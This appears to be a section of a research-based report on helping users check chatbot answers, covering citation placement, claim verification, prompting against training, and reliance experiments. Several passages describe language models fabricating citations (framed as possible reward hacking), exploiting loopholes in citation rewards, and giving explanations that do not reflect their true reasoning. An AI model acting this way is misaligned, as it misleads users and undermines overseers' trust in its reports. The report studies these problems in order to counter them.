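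Each type of explanation had 100 comparisons and its own set of questions, so 27 against 23 isn't good evidence that citations should go next to the claim. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Although the explanations made it almost explicit which answer was weaker, people still didn't prefer the better one 45% of the time. Some said they preferred an answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. On matters of taste, such as the best Marvel film, some considered sources irrelevant.

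The better reason to put citations beside the claims they support is that readers can check a claim with less work. If an answer about a grant makes six claims and lists six links at the end, an applicant who doubts the deadline may have to open several to find the right one. A citation beside the deadline shows them which link to open.

Quoting the relevant passage saves readers more work than only linking to it. An applicant who sees "Applications must arrive within ten working days of publication" under the answer doesn't have to search a twelve-page notice for the deadline. This fits the finding in *To Believe or Not To Believe* that people checked faster with short passages. The quotation should include enough of the surrounding text to show any exceptions, and a link to the rest.

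### Marking claims as supported or unsupported

A program can also check the claims and show the results in the text. Gemini's "Double-check response" option, available for some answers, highlights accurate claims in green and doubtful ones in red. But people who trust the answer are unlikely to choose this option.

For questions about scientific papers, the PaperTrail system automatically splits both the answer and the papers into claims, then matches them. Red cards show relevant claims from the papers that the answer omits, and cards in another colour show claims that it includes. Parts of the answer that match nothing in the papers may be unsupported.

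The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that an LLM had written about papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, where clicking on a sentence opened its source text. The ordinary interface was already a fairly good design, and the main difference was that PaperTrail matched claims.

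| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

*PaperTrail* reports a statistically significant drop in trust in the LLM but no measurable change in reliance, and participants left its text largely unchanged. They had about 20 minutes per draft, and more than half mentioned a lack of time. The system had prepared answers to a list of suggested questions, but it took about 90 seconds on average to answer a new one. One participant reported depending on the AI more because there was no time to check it.

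The result doesn't prove that the marks had no effect on reliance. The sample was small, and the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, mostly because they didn't engage with the task or ran into delays. The measure also counts only how many words people changed, so someone who checked a sentence, found it correct and kept it scores the same as someone who never read it.

Marks are also a problem when the program that makes them is unreliable. Suppose HallOumi, the model that Agnoli and colleagues used to audit health overviews, had marked the 100 statements in their test red or green. A reader could find 30 of the 33 unsupported statements by checking only the 46 marked red. But about a third of the red marks would be false warnings, and a reader who noticed this might start to ignore them all. Green marks are riskier because they may lead people to skip the check, so a label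 such as "matches the cited page" is safer than "correct".

### Making contradictions visible

People can sometimes catch an error without opening a source if the answer contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the populations it then gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half.

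Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People still accepted these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident and only on certain questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference. Each contradiction was visible on the screen, but people had to compare two numbers with a third to notice it.

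A program can do that comparison for the reader. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* presents a chatbot that analyses what visitors do on a website. If it reports that 31.3% of mobile users in South Africa abandon their shopping carts, the reader can point at the figure to open a panel showing that 67.3% of these users put something in a cart, 36% went on to the checkout, and the difference is 31.3 points.

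The researchers ran two experiments, each with 90 people divided into three groups. One group saw only the chatbot's claims, another also saw the code that produced them, and the third saw the panel with the steps. Participants rated how accurate each claim seemed, from −3 to +3. When every claim was right, the average rating was 0.93 without an explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the steps.

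In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong. According to one, the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, but the ratio in the data was 1,844. For the group with the panel, the researchers marked the wrong claim and the conflicting figure in red.

| What people saw | Average rating of right claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
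| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

This is the largest effect in any of the five experiments, but the task was also the easiest. The panel was already open, so nobody had to decide to look. The researchers had placed the red marks themselves, so every mark was correct and no error went unmarked. The experiment shows that people believe accurate warnings, but not that they would find errors from the steps alone. It also measured how accurate people thought the claims were, not what they would do with them.

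The code contained much of the same information as the panel, but people who saw the code were on average undecided about the wrong claims. Most of these participants had little or no programming experience, so Woods and Sarter's distinction between available data and observability applies.

A chatbot that retrieves several pages can also show where they contradict each other. If the agency's notice gives Monday and a consultancy's page gives Friday, the screen should put both dates side by side above the rest of the answer. A reader who has to open two links to find the conflict will probably miss it.

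### A pause or a question before accepting

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that push people to check, for example by delaying the answer, asking users for their own answer first, or requiring them to look at the evidence before they continue. Biswas and Lin summarise earlier experiments as showing that these designs can reduce over-reliance but require more effort.

Screens that make people check answers demand effort, which limits how widely designers can use them. PaperTrail notes that people tend to work around or abandon a system with too much friction, while too little leaves their behaviour unchanged. Forcing people to engage with explanations can also make them less satisfied. The paper describes an earlier test in which withholding the direct answer reduced over-reliance, but the methods that reduced it often took more time and didn't reliably improve appropriate reliance.

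Asking for the user's own answer first isn't enough. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, everyone made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, but showing them the AI's reasoning still made them follow the recommendation more often.

A question works best when it asks about something the user knows and the chatbot doesn't. An applicant who is asked "Is the agency closed on any weekday between 5 and 19 June?" knows exactly what to check, and their answer may change the deadline. "Are you sure you want to continue?" gives them nothing to think about, and after a few times they will click through it without reading. No experiment described here tested a question about something only the user knows, so a developer should try it on users before relying on it.

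### What a check costs

The results make more sense in terms of what a check costs the reader and what it saves. A feature helps when it makes finding an error cheaper than overlooking it. For a single answer:

> Gain from checking = (error rate × share of errors the check finds × cost of an error) − cost of the check

Suppose one in ten of the grant chatbot's answers is wrong, and a check finds 90% of the errors. If the chatbot misdescribes a form, the applicant loses ten minutes. If it gives a deadline that is too late, the applicant loses the 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, that went into the application. On average, a check saves 0.9 minutes for an answer about a form (0.1 × 0.9 × 10) and 108 minutes for an answer about a deadline (0.1 × 0.9 × 1,200).

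| What the screen offers | Minutes per check | Gain for a form (minutes) | Gain for a deadline (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the agency's home page | 6 | −5.1 | +102 |
| Link to the right notice | 3 | −2.1 | +105 |
| Passage quoted under the claim | 0.25 | +0.65 | +107.75 |

An applicant who doesn't open links about forms is being sensible, because checking them takes more time than it saves on average. If the answer quotes the source passage, checking becomes worthwhile, because reading the quote takes only 15 seconds.

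Every check in the table is worthwhile for deadlines, but applicants may still skip one because they don't know the error rate. An applicant who believes that only one answer in 1,000 is wrong will expect a check to save about 1.1 minutes (0.001 × 0.9 × 1,200). Spending three minutes on the notice then seems like a waste of time, while reading a passage for 15 seconds still seems worthwhile. Quick checks therefore matter most for people who trust the chatbot too much, who are also the least likely to open a link.

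Accurate warnings help by directing people to the answers most likely to be wrong. If each check takes a minute and one answer in ten is wrong, a reader who checks everything spends about 10 minutes for every error found. If a program marks some answers as doubtful and 40% of those are wrong, a reader who checks only the marked answers spends about 2.5 minutes per error.

This account fits most of the experiments. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount however well they did, so participants who spent a minute opening a source earned nothing extra for it. PaperTrail's users were short of time, worked on papers they didn't know well and lost nothing if the final text was wrong, so they had good reason to leave the draft alone even after their trust fell. In the study of website data, the check was already on the screen and the error was marked in red.

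Ding and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because people ignored the citations on 90% of answers even though looking took only a second. One reason may be that the mouse revealed only a web address, which seldom settles whether an answer is right. Habit probably matters too, since many people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source. None of the five experiments varied how much effort checking took while keeping everything else the same, so the explanation based on effort is plausible but untested.

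### A screen for the grant chatbot

The funding agency could apply this by showing more evidence where errors cost more. For a question about a form, a link beside the claim to the relevant line is enough. For a deadline, the screen could show:

> **Applications close on Friday 19 June.**
>
> The agency wrote in its notice of 5 June, "Applications must arrive within ten working days of publication." [Open the notice at this line]
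>
> I counted every weekday as a working day and did not check for closures. Is the agency closed on any weekday between 5 and 19 June?

The applicant can compare the date with the rule without leaving the page. If a retrieved page gives a different deadline, that deadline should appear directly under the first line, with the page's publisher and date. If the applicant asks the chatbot to add the deadline to a calendar, the chatbot can require an answer to the question first.

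The wording should be plain. Yazan found that a warm conversational style made people agree more with a chatbot when it was wrong, so the chatbot should not introduce a deadline with "Great news, you still have plenty of time!" The agency should also not add the question to every answer. If applicants have to confirm the name of a form and the agency's opening hours, they will probably have stopped reading by the time they reach the question about the closure on 10 June.

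## Choosing between prompts, training and added checks

The quickest way for the funding agency to improve its chatbot is to add "Cite your sources, rate their reliability and explain your reasoning" to the prompt. This is prompt-level steering, which means changing a model's behaviour through written instructions without changing the model. It takes almost no effort, and the next answer will probably contain a citation, a rating and an explanation. But the instruction only changes the form of the answer, so the citation may still not support the claim, and the explanation may have little to do with how the model got the date.

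The agency could instead pay for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's parameters. Or it could leave the model unchanged and add programs that check its output.

### One instruction, clause by clause

The effect of telling a model to "cite your sources" depends on whether the prompt includes retrieved documents. If it does, the model can cite one by number, and the link will at least open a real document. Otherwise, the model can only generate text that looks like a reference.

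Some prompts include rules that a model can't follow reliably. For example, van Dort and Heuss used a prompt with the rule "Never cite information you didn't get from the document," but a model has no record of which words came from the document.

The instruction "rate their reliability" works best when the prompt includes each page's publisher and date. The model can then report, for example, that a page belongs to a consultancy and dates from March. If the model has only the page's text, a label such as "high reliability" is mostly a guess based on the page's style. The rating also may not affect the answer. Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to weigh credibility usually didn't stop them from favoring repeated claims.

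A model told to "Explain your reasoning" will give reasons, but they may not be the ones that led to its answer. A better instruction is "Quote the rule, show the calculation and state any assumption", because the applicant can then check the count of ten working days.

### What happens when a prompt asks for citations

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models questions with and without a request for references, and without web access. A program found no formal citations in the 3,030 answers given without the request, but it applied stricter rules to these answers than to the others. When the prompt asked for references, database lookups could not confirm 11.4% of those from GPT-5-mini and 56.8% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, with the other models in between. Naser correctly concludes that the request causes models to invent references, but dropping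 the request also leaves every claim without a source.

In a November 2026 paper, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi asked 12 downloadable models 900 questions about US court cases, scientific papers and medical research. Nine of the models had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When the prompt asked these nine for at least two academic citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. This count includes real works cited for claims they don't support. Asking for citations raised the share by 28 percentage points compared with asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources.

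These figures depend on Naboulsi's correction to the checking procedure. Under the procedure planned in advance, the rise was from 31.7% to 57.2%, and the gap between the two prompts was 13 points. Part of the rise also comes from answers containing more citations. An answer counts as fabricated if even one citation is bad, and across all 12 models the request raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. The result therefore doesn't mean that each citation became less reliable. None of the models was a leading commercial one, and they answered without retrieved documents.

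Another prompt stated that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation. With this prompt, 32% of answers contained a citation, compared with 67% when the prompt only asked for citations. A developer should include this statement and accept that some answers will have no source.

A model can follow an instruction about the form of its answer while the content gets worse. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models for references on 144 questions, without retrieval. One version required references from a particular range of years, typically the most recent five. At most 2.6% of the references were outside the range, but the share that a program could confirm as real fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. A check of dates and formatting would not have detected this drop.

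The date limit may have caused harm by steering the models towards papers that seldom appear in their training data. All ten models Naser tested likewise invented more references when asked for recent work than for classic work. Because the grant agency needs this year's notice, it should retrieve that notice rather than rely on an instruction to "use current sources".

Even when models can search, how often they cite sources isn't a good guide to their accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models with a prompt that told them to cite any sources they consulted. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Six models are too few to rule out a link between citing and accuracy.

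A model may even copy its citation from the instructions. *OmniTrace* (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that can process sound and video, to cite a source after every sentence. In 32 of the 120 audio answers that gave a time span, the span was the example from the prompt. On documents, hiding the passages that a tracing method picked out affected the model's output 1.7 times as much as hiding the same number of passages the model had cited.

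### Prompts for expressing uncertainty

A prompt can also ask a model to express doubt when it is unsure. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested such prompts on 16 models. They estimated a model's internal confidence by asking the same question 20 more times and measuring how often the new answers agreed with the first. Another LLM rated how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. The score for each claim is:

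> Faithfulness = 1 − the difference between decisiveness and internal confidence

If the chatbot flatly states "Applications close on Friday" but only 60% of its repeated answers agree, the answer scores 0.6. "Probably Friday" would score 1 if the judge rated its decisiveness at 0.6. The researchers average the scores so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that states everything flatly therefore gets about 0.5.

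Without special instructions, most of the models scored about 0.5 or less. Simple requests to express uncertainty helped a little, and their exact wording made no consistent difference. The team then tried "metacognitive" prompts, named after the ability to monitor one's own thinking. These prompts describe the model as good at sensing its own confidence and give examples of hedging phrases. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.75 with these prompts, up from 0.57 with a simple request, and Llama 3.1 70B scored about 0.73, up from 0.53.

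Most of this gain came from the hedging phrases. When the researchers removed the description of the model's self-awareness, both models still scored about 0.69. Developers can probably get much of the benefit by supplying good examples of cautious wording.

A bigger problem is that, by the same formula, a model that expressed medium confidence in every sentence would score 0.75, as high as the best results here, although its hedges wouldn't help anyone tell a doubtful deadline from a certain one. The score also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a model that gives the same wrong date every time would score higher by stating it firmly. People preferred the answers from metacognitive prompts to those from a simple request in 83% of comparisons, but this doesn't show that they could catch the errors in those answers.

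In June 2026, Gani, Meskin and colleagues tested whether these prompts also work on models that reason at length before answering (*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*). They estimated each model's internal confidence separately from its internal representations, its token probabilities and repeated sampling. The prompts improved accuracy but left average faithfulness almost unchanged by all three estimates.

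The team also compared ordinary models with versions trained further on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, this training cut the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording from 0.80 to 0.46, while one measure of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The traces contained more hesitation and self-correction, but these didn't reflect greater internal uncertainty.

Gani and colleagues scored the wording of the reasoning traces, which users of the main commercial products don't see in full. The same prompts might still improve the final answers. Today's leading models reason before they answer, so a developer can't assume that results from 2025 apply to them, and should test the prompt on the model that will run the chatbot.

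### What ordinary training rewards

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early systems trained to support their answers with quotations from web pages. Both based the reward, which is the score an output gets during training, on people's judgements of which answers were better. Newer methods often use a language model as the judge instead, which makes it practical to grade thousands of answers but introduces the judge's mistakes into the rewards.

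Ordinary post-training can make a model sound more certain than it should. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three small models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.4%, while its average stated confidence rose from 48.2% to 91.8%. Higher stated confidence isn't always harmful, because the models often stated too little before tuning. The calibration error of stated confidence fell in six of nine comparisons.

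Training might also encourage fake citations. Naboulsi built a program that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, such as how many there were, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A human grader who counts links without opening them would make the same mistake. This doesn't prove that careless grading causes fabrication, because the models may just be following the instruction to cite. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes too.

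### Rewarding verified citations

Suppose a reward depends only on the share of claims with a supporting citation. A model could earn full marks by writing "The agency publishes a notice" and citing the notice, while leaving out the deadline. To prevent this, the trainer has to specify which facts the answer must establish.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, did this for search questions that require several linked facts. An LLM breaks each question into these facts in advance. A judge then gives credit for a fact only if the answer names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and it connects to the final answer through other supported facts. The reward is:

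> Reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of facts established ÷ highest share in any attempt)

"Correct" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the best attempt establishes eight of ten facts. A correct answer that establishes six scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.925. A correct guess without evidence scores 0.7, and a wrong answer scores 0, however good its citations are.

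The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model in this way and compared it with one rewarded only for correct final answers. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the model trained with the citation reward got 24.8% right and the other got 18.9%. On questions both could solve, rewarding only the final answer reduced the average number of supported facts from 6.2 to 5.3 out of about 10. The citation reward raised it to 6.6, so about a third of the facts still lacked support.

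Zhang and colleagues also had to close several loopholes. They counted at most 20 web addresses per answer so that a model couldn't raise its score by citing huge numbers of pages. When they dropped the requirement that facts connect to the answer, a smaller model learned to collect supported but irrelevant facts, and its accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. When they rewarded good citations in wrong answers as well as right ones, its accuracy fell to 13.3%. The method only works for questions whose parts are known in advance, and few applicants ask questions like that.

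Other rewards are easier to exploit. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of its citation reward on how well the citations support the claims and 40% on their format, so well-formatted citations that don't support the claims could still earn up to 0.4 out of 1. Its judge may also rate a claim as fully supported when the source backs only "most information" in it.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) presents a small model trained to find the paper that a published author cited at a given point in a text. The model is rewarded only for finding that paper, even if a different one supports the text equally well. Training for citations can also make answers worse, so a developer should measure accuracy before and after. *C²-Cite* (2026) reports that fine-tuning directly on answers with citations lowered correctness compared with the same training without them.

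### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Standard training on questions with known answers usually rewards only correctness. A model then loses nothing by guessing, because declining scores no better than being wrong. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, have the model state a confidence, *p*, with each answer and include it in the reward:

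> Reward = 2*p* × correct − *p*²

Suppose the grant chatbot has a 60% chance of being right about a deadline.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The average is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of being right, so hedging every answer equally also lowers it. Suppose half of the chatbot's deadlines have a 90% chance of being right and the other half 30%. If it states 60% for all of them, it averages 0.36. If it states 90% for the first half and 30% for the second, it averages 0.45.

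But a model can still score well by making only safe claims. A statement with a 99% chance of being right earns 0.98 on average, far more than an uncertain deadline, so the model could leave the deadline out of an open-ended reply. A fixed set of mathematics questions avoids this problem because the model can't choose what to answer.

Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct way to reward abstaining. They gave the model a confidence threshold and based the penalty for a wrong answer on it. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline. But the trained model declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty, and it barely responded to changes in the threshold.

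Training the model to state its confidence and using a program to decide whether to show the answer worked better. The agency could then require 95% confidence for answers about deadlines and 60% for descriptions of forms, without retraining the model.

The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, its AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.72 to 0.90. GPT-5, which they only prompted for its confidence, scored 0.71. The small model's accuracy was 39.5%, slightly higher than the 36.1% it reached with standard training.

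Some of this ability carried over to a test of obscure facts, where the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, although the model got only 5.8% of the answers right. GPT-5's AUC on this test was 0.84. The small model's calibration error (0.46) was about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's (0.45) but clearly higher than Grok-4's (0.31), although the abstract describes it as on par with both.

### Rewarding a match with internal uncertainty

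*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RLMF, that trains a model to give a confidence score for each sentence. The main reward depends on how closely these scores match the model's consistency across repeated answers. The model also predicts how many of its scores will match, and good answers count for more in training when this prediction is accurate.

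Suppose an answer's main reward is 0.2 above the average of the other attempts, and 80% of its sentences have a well-matched score. The method doubles this advantage to 0.4 if the model predicted 80%, but raises it only to 0.35 if the model predicted 30%.

Across ten sets of questions, this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3 8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. With metacognitive prompts, the same two models reached only 0.67 and 0.63, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. A model can't easily score near 0.84 by hedging everything equally, unless its internal confidence varies little. The trained models' hedging also matched their internal confidence about equally well at high and low levels of confidence, which uniform hedging wouldn't achieve.

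A second LLM then turned the numbers into phrases such as "probably", with almost no loss of faithfulness. A developer could use this step to adapt the wording for different audiences without repeating the training.

The trained models were still wrong more often than the large ones. Llama answered 41% of questions correctly and Qwen 57%, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the main reward compares confidence with consistency, a model could earn it by being consistently wrong. The method includes smaller rewards for correctness and ordinary calibration to discourage this. Even so, Llama's internal confidence matched its accuracy better after standard reinforcement learning than after RLMF.

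### Rewarding honest reports

Researchers can also reward a model for reporting honestly on what it did. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described training a version of GPT-5 to add a "confession" after its answer that reported whether it had followed its instructions. A judge rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the answer.

Training suits faults that a judge can check in the record, such as skipping a required search. Rewarding a true account of why the model chose an answer such as "Friday" is much harder, because the trainer doesn't know the cause either. Trainers could plant hints and reward the model for mentioning them, but it might learn to mention only obvious hints. Rewarding plausible explanations would make the problem worse, because the model would learn to write more convincing justifications whether or not they are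 true.

### What developers' guidelines ask for

Leading developers publish guidelines on how they want their models to behave, and these already cover part of the agency's instruction. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks for calibrated uncertainty and for reasoning that reflects the true reasons behind the model's behaviour. Developers use these documents in training, so they may have more influence than a line in a prompt, but they don't show whether the models behave as intended.

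Developers report results for new models in system cards, but the agency still needs its own test because those results may not measure what the agency wants to know. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025, for example, reports how often factual claims contained errors, not how often citations supported the claims they were cited for.

### Checks outside the model

A program can enforce some rules that a model might not follow if they were only in its prompt. For example, it can reject citations to passages the system never retrieved and delete broken links.

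Database lookups are more reliable when they find a reference than when they don't. In a sample that Zhao and colleagues checked by hand, 31 of the 32 references their program had confirmed were real. Of 35 that it had left unresolved, 16 were fabricated, four were real, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the other 15 were real. Naboulsi's lookups agreed with a person's labels only 46% of the time, so Naboulsi added an LLM that searched the web for the references the databases hadn't confirmed.

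Comparing models is another way to check references. Naser found that 95.6% of works cited by at least three models were real, as were 88.9% of those that one model cited at least twice in repeated runs. A simple program that used only the text of a reference also distinguished real references from invented ones fairly well (AUC 0.83 to 0.88). Agreement between models probably favours famous works, and it indicates only that a work exists.

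A second model can check support by comparing each claim with its passage. Suppose the agency's chatbot makes 600 claims, 480 of them supported, and the checker makes mistakes as often as HallOumi did in Agnoli and colleagues' audit. It would keep about 365 supported claims and 11 unsupported ones. The share of claims with support would rise from 80% to 97%, above the contract's 95%, but the chatbot would lose almost a quarter of its supported claims. Sending doubtful claims back for revision, as LegalCiteTrust does, could save some of them.

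The best way to check a calculation is to have ordinary software do it instead of the model. The chatbot can extract "ten working days" and the publication date from the notice, and a calendar program with the agency's closure dates can work out the deadline. Users can then see the calculation that actually produced the date, though the model may still have misread the rule.

The agency should start with retrieval, a short prompt and these checks, because it can change them in an afternoon and they work with models it can't retrain. The prompt should tell the model to include a quotation, state its assumptions, and decline to answer if the notice doesn't answer the question. Fine-tuning makes sense if tests show the model still confidently states wrong deadlines, and if the agency has enough questions with known answers to train on.

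| What the agency wants | Prompt | Training | Outside checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A source that exists | Works with retrieval; without it, asking for references brings invented ones | Can improve searching | Look up each reference and delete broken links | Strong |
| A source that supports the claim | Adds citations but doesn't ensure support | Raises support but leaves gaps | A second model compares the claim with the passage | Moderate; checkers also reject good claims |
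| A source the model used | Can't guarantee it | The citation rewards described here don't test it | Alter documents before launch and see whether answers change | Moderate for the problem, weak for any remedy |
| A credible source | Can report a publisher and date it has been given | Improved how one small model weighed sources | A program ranks sources and adds their details | Weak |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | Modest and uneven effects | Clear gains in small models | Test stated confidence against known answers; hide answers below a threshold | Moderate |
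| A rationale people can check | Can show rules, steps and assumptions | Little direct evidence | A program repeats the calculation | Strong for sums, weak for judgements |
| A true account of how the model reached its answer | Can't guarantee it | Early work on admitting broken instructions | Planted hints can expose some omissions | Weak |

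## Testing whether people rely on the right answers

Even a chatbot with a careful prompt, good citations and a clear interface will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can tell from the software alone whether users will notice. Finding out requires giving people a mix of right and wrong advice and recording what they do with it.

### How a reliance test works

1. Collect questions with known answers, and prepare advice that is right for some questions and wrong for others.
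2. Ask a person one of the questions and record their own answer.
3. Show them the advice, on the same screen that real users will see.
4. Let them keep or change their answer, and record the final one.
5. Sort the results by whether the first answer was right and whether the advice was right.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of which recorded people's own answers before showing them advice. Without that first answer, a tester can't tell whether the advice changed the person's answer. If a doctor gives the right answer after seeing correct advice, she may have changed her mind or known the answer all along.

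Advice can correct people only when they start out wrong and the advice is right. It can mislead them only when they start out right and the advice is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, defined a measure for each situation:

> Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switches to the right advice ÷ all cases where the first answer is wrong and the advice is right
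>
> Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. Someone who always follows the advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. A tester needs both numbers because a new design that raises RAIR and lowers RSR may only have made people more compliant.

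Designers make people think harder by asking them to answer before they see the model's advice, so a test that uses this step may make users look more careful than they are in everyday use. Researchers can measure this effect by adding a comparison group that sees the advice straight away.

### The dermatology study

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, from August 2026, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA and the passages it cited. CORA is a system that retrieves passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. The physicians marked each passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a downloadable model much less capable than the best models at the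 time.

Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts are enough to work out the full breakdown:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| All cases | | 736 | 608 | 128 |

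The first row gives a RAIR of 110 ÷ 171, or 64.3%, and the second gives an RSR of 31 ÷ 48, or 64.6%. The physicians weren't following CORA blindly, since that would have put RSR near zero. Oddly, in six cases a physician who agreed with CORA on the right answer then switched to a wrong one.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people who use an AI with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. The physicians did less well by that standard. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so they would have scored about five points higher by copying every answer. They would have scored 94% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it. They rejected CORA's right advice much more often than they accepted its wrong advice (61 times against 17), mainly because most of its advice was right.

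### What the average hides

The results look quite different when split by whether the physician judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support it.

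This doesn't show up in the average because CORA was wrong only about one time in eight. When citations seemed supportive, physicians corrected 93 mistakes after right advice and gave up 15 right answers after wrong advice, a net gain of 78. When citations didn't seem supportive, the net gain was 15 (17 corrected and 2 given up). These gains add up to 93, but the overall gain was 87 because in six other cases physicians gave up a right answer that CORA agreed with. So most of the improvement came from the cases where physicians were easiest to mislead. A hospital that measured only accuracy would see a success but would not learn that its doctors had become poor at catching the remaining errors.

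The physicians had reason to trust answers that citations appeared to support. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But physicians had little protection against wrong answers that also appeared to be supported.

### What the study can't show

The split doesn't prove that the citations misled anyone. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found a wrong answer convincing may have rated its passage more generously. Some questions may also have both a tempting wrong answer and a passage that seems to fit it, and then physicians might have changed their minds even without seeing the passage.

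Every physician saw citations, so the study did not measure how they would have responded to the same wrong answers without them. All of the physicians also received advice before answering a second time, so part of the overall improvement may come from simply thinking again.

The samples for wrong advice are also small. The 95% confidence interval for RSR runs from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

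The physicians also read the citations under unusual conditions. They had to judge every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted and the source's name hidden. Busy doctors might skip the passages, or defer more to a guideline they recognise.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether citations cause the harm, researchers have to assign them at random. The dermatology researchers propose varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the evidence separately. Each right or wrong answer could come with one of four things:

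- a passage that states the answer
- a passage on the right topic that doesn't settle the question
- a passage that contradicts the answer
- no citation

A passage that states a wrong answer has to come from a mistaken or outdated source, such as a guideline that doctors no longer follow.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran a similar study in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI gave an overall verdict, and some participants also saw its separate verdicts from the photos and from the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Seeing the separate verdicts agree still made people follow the AI more.

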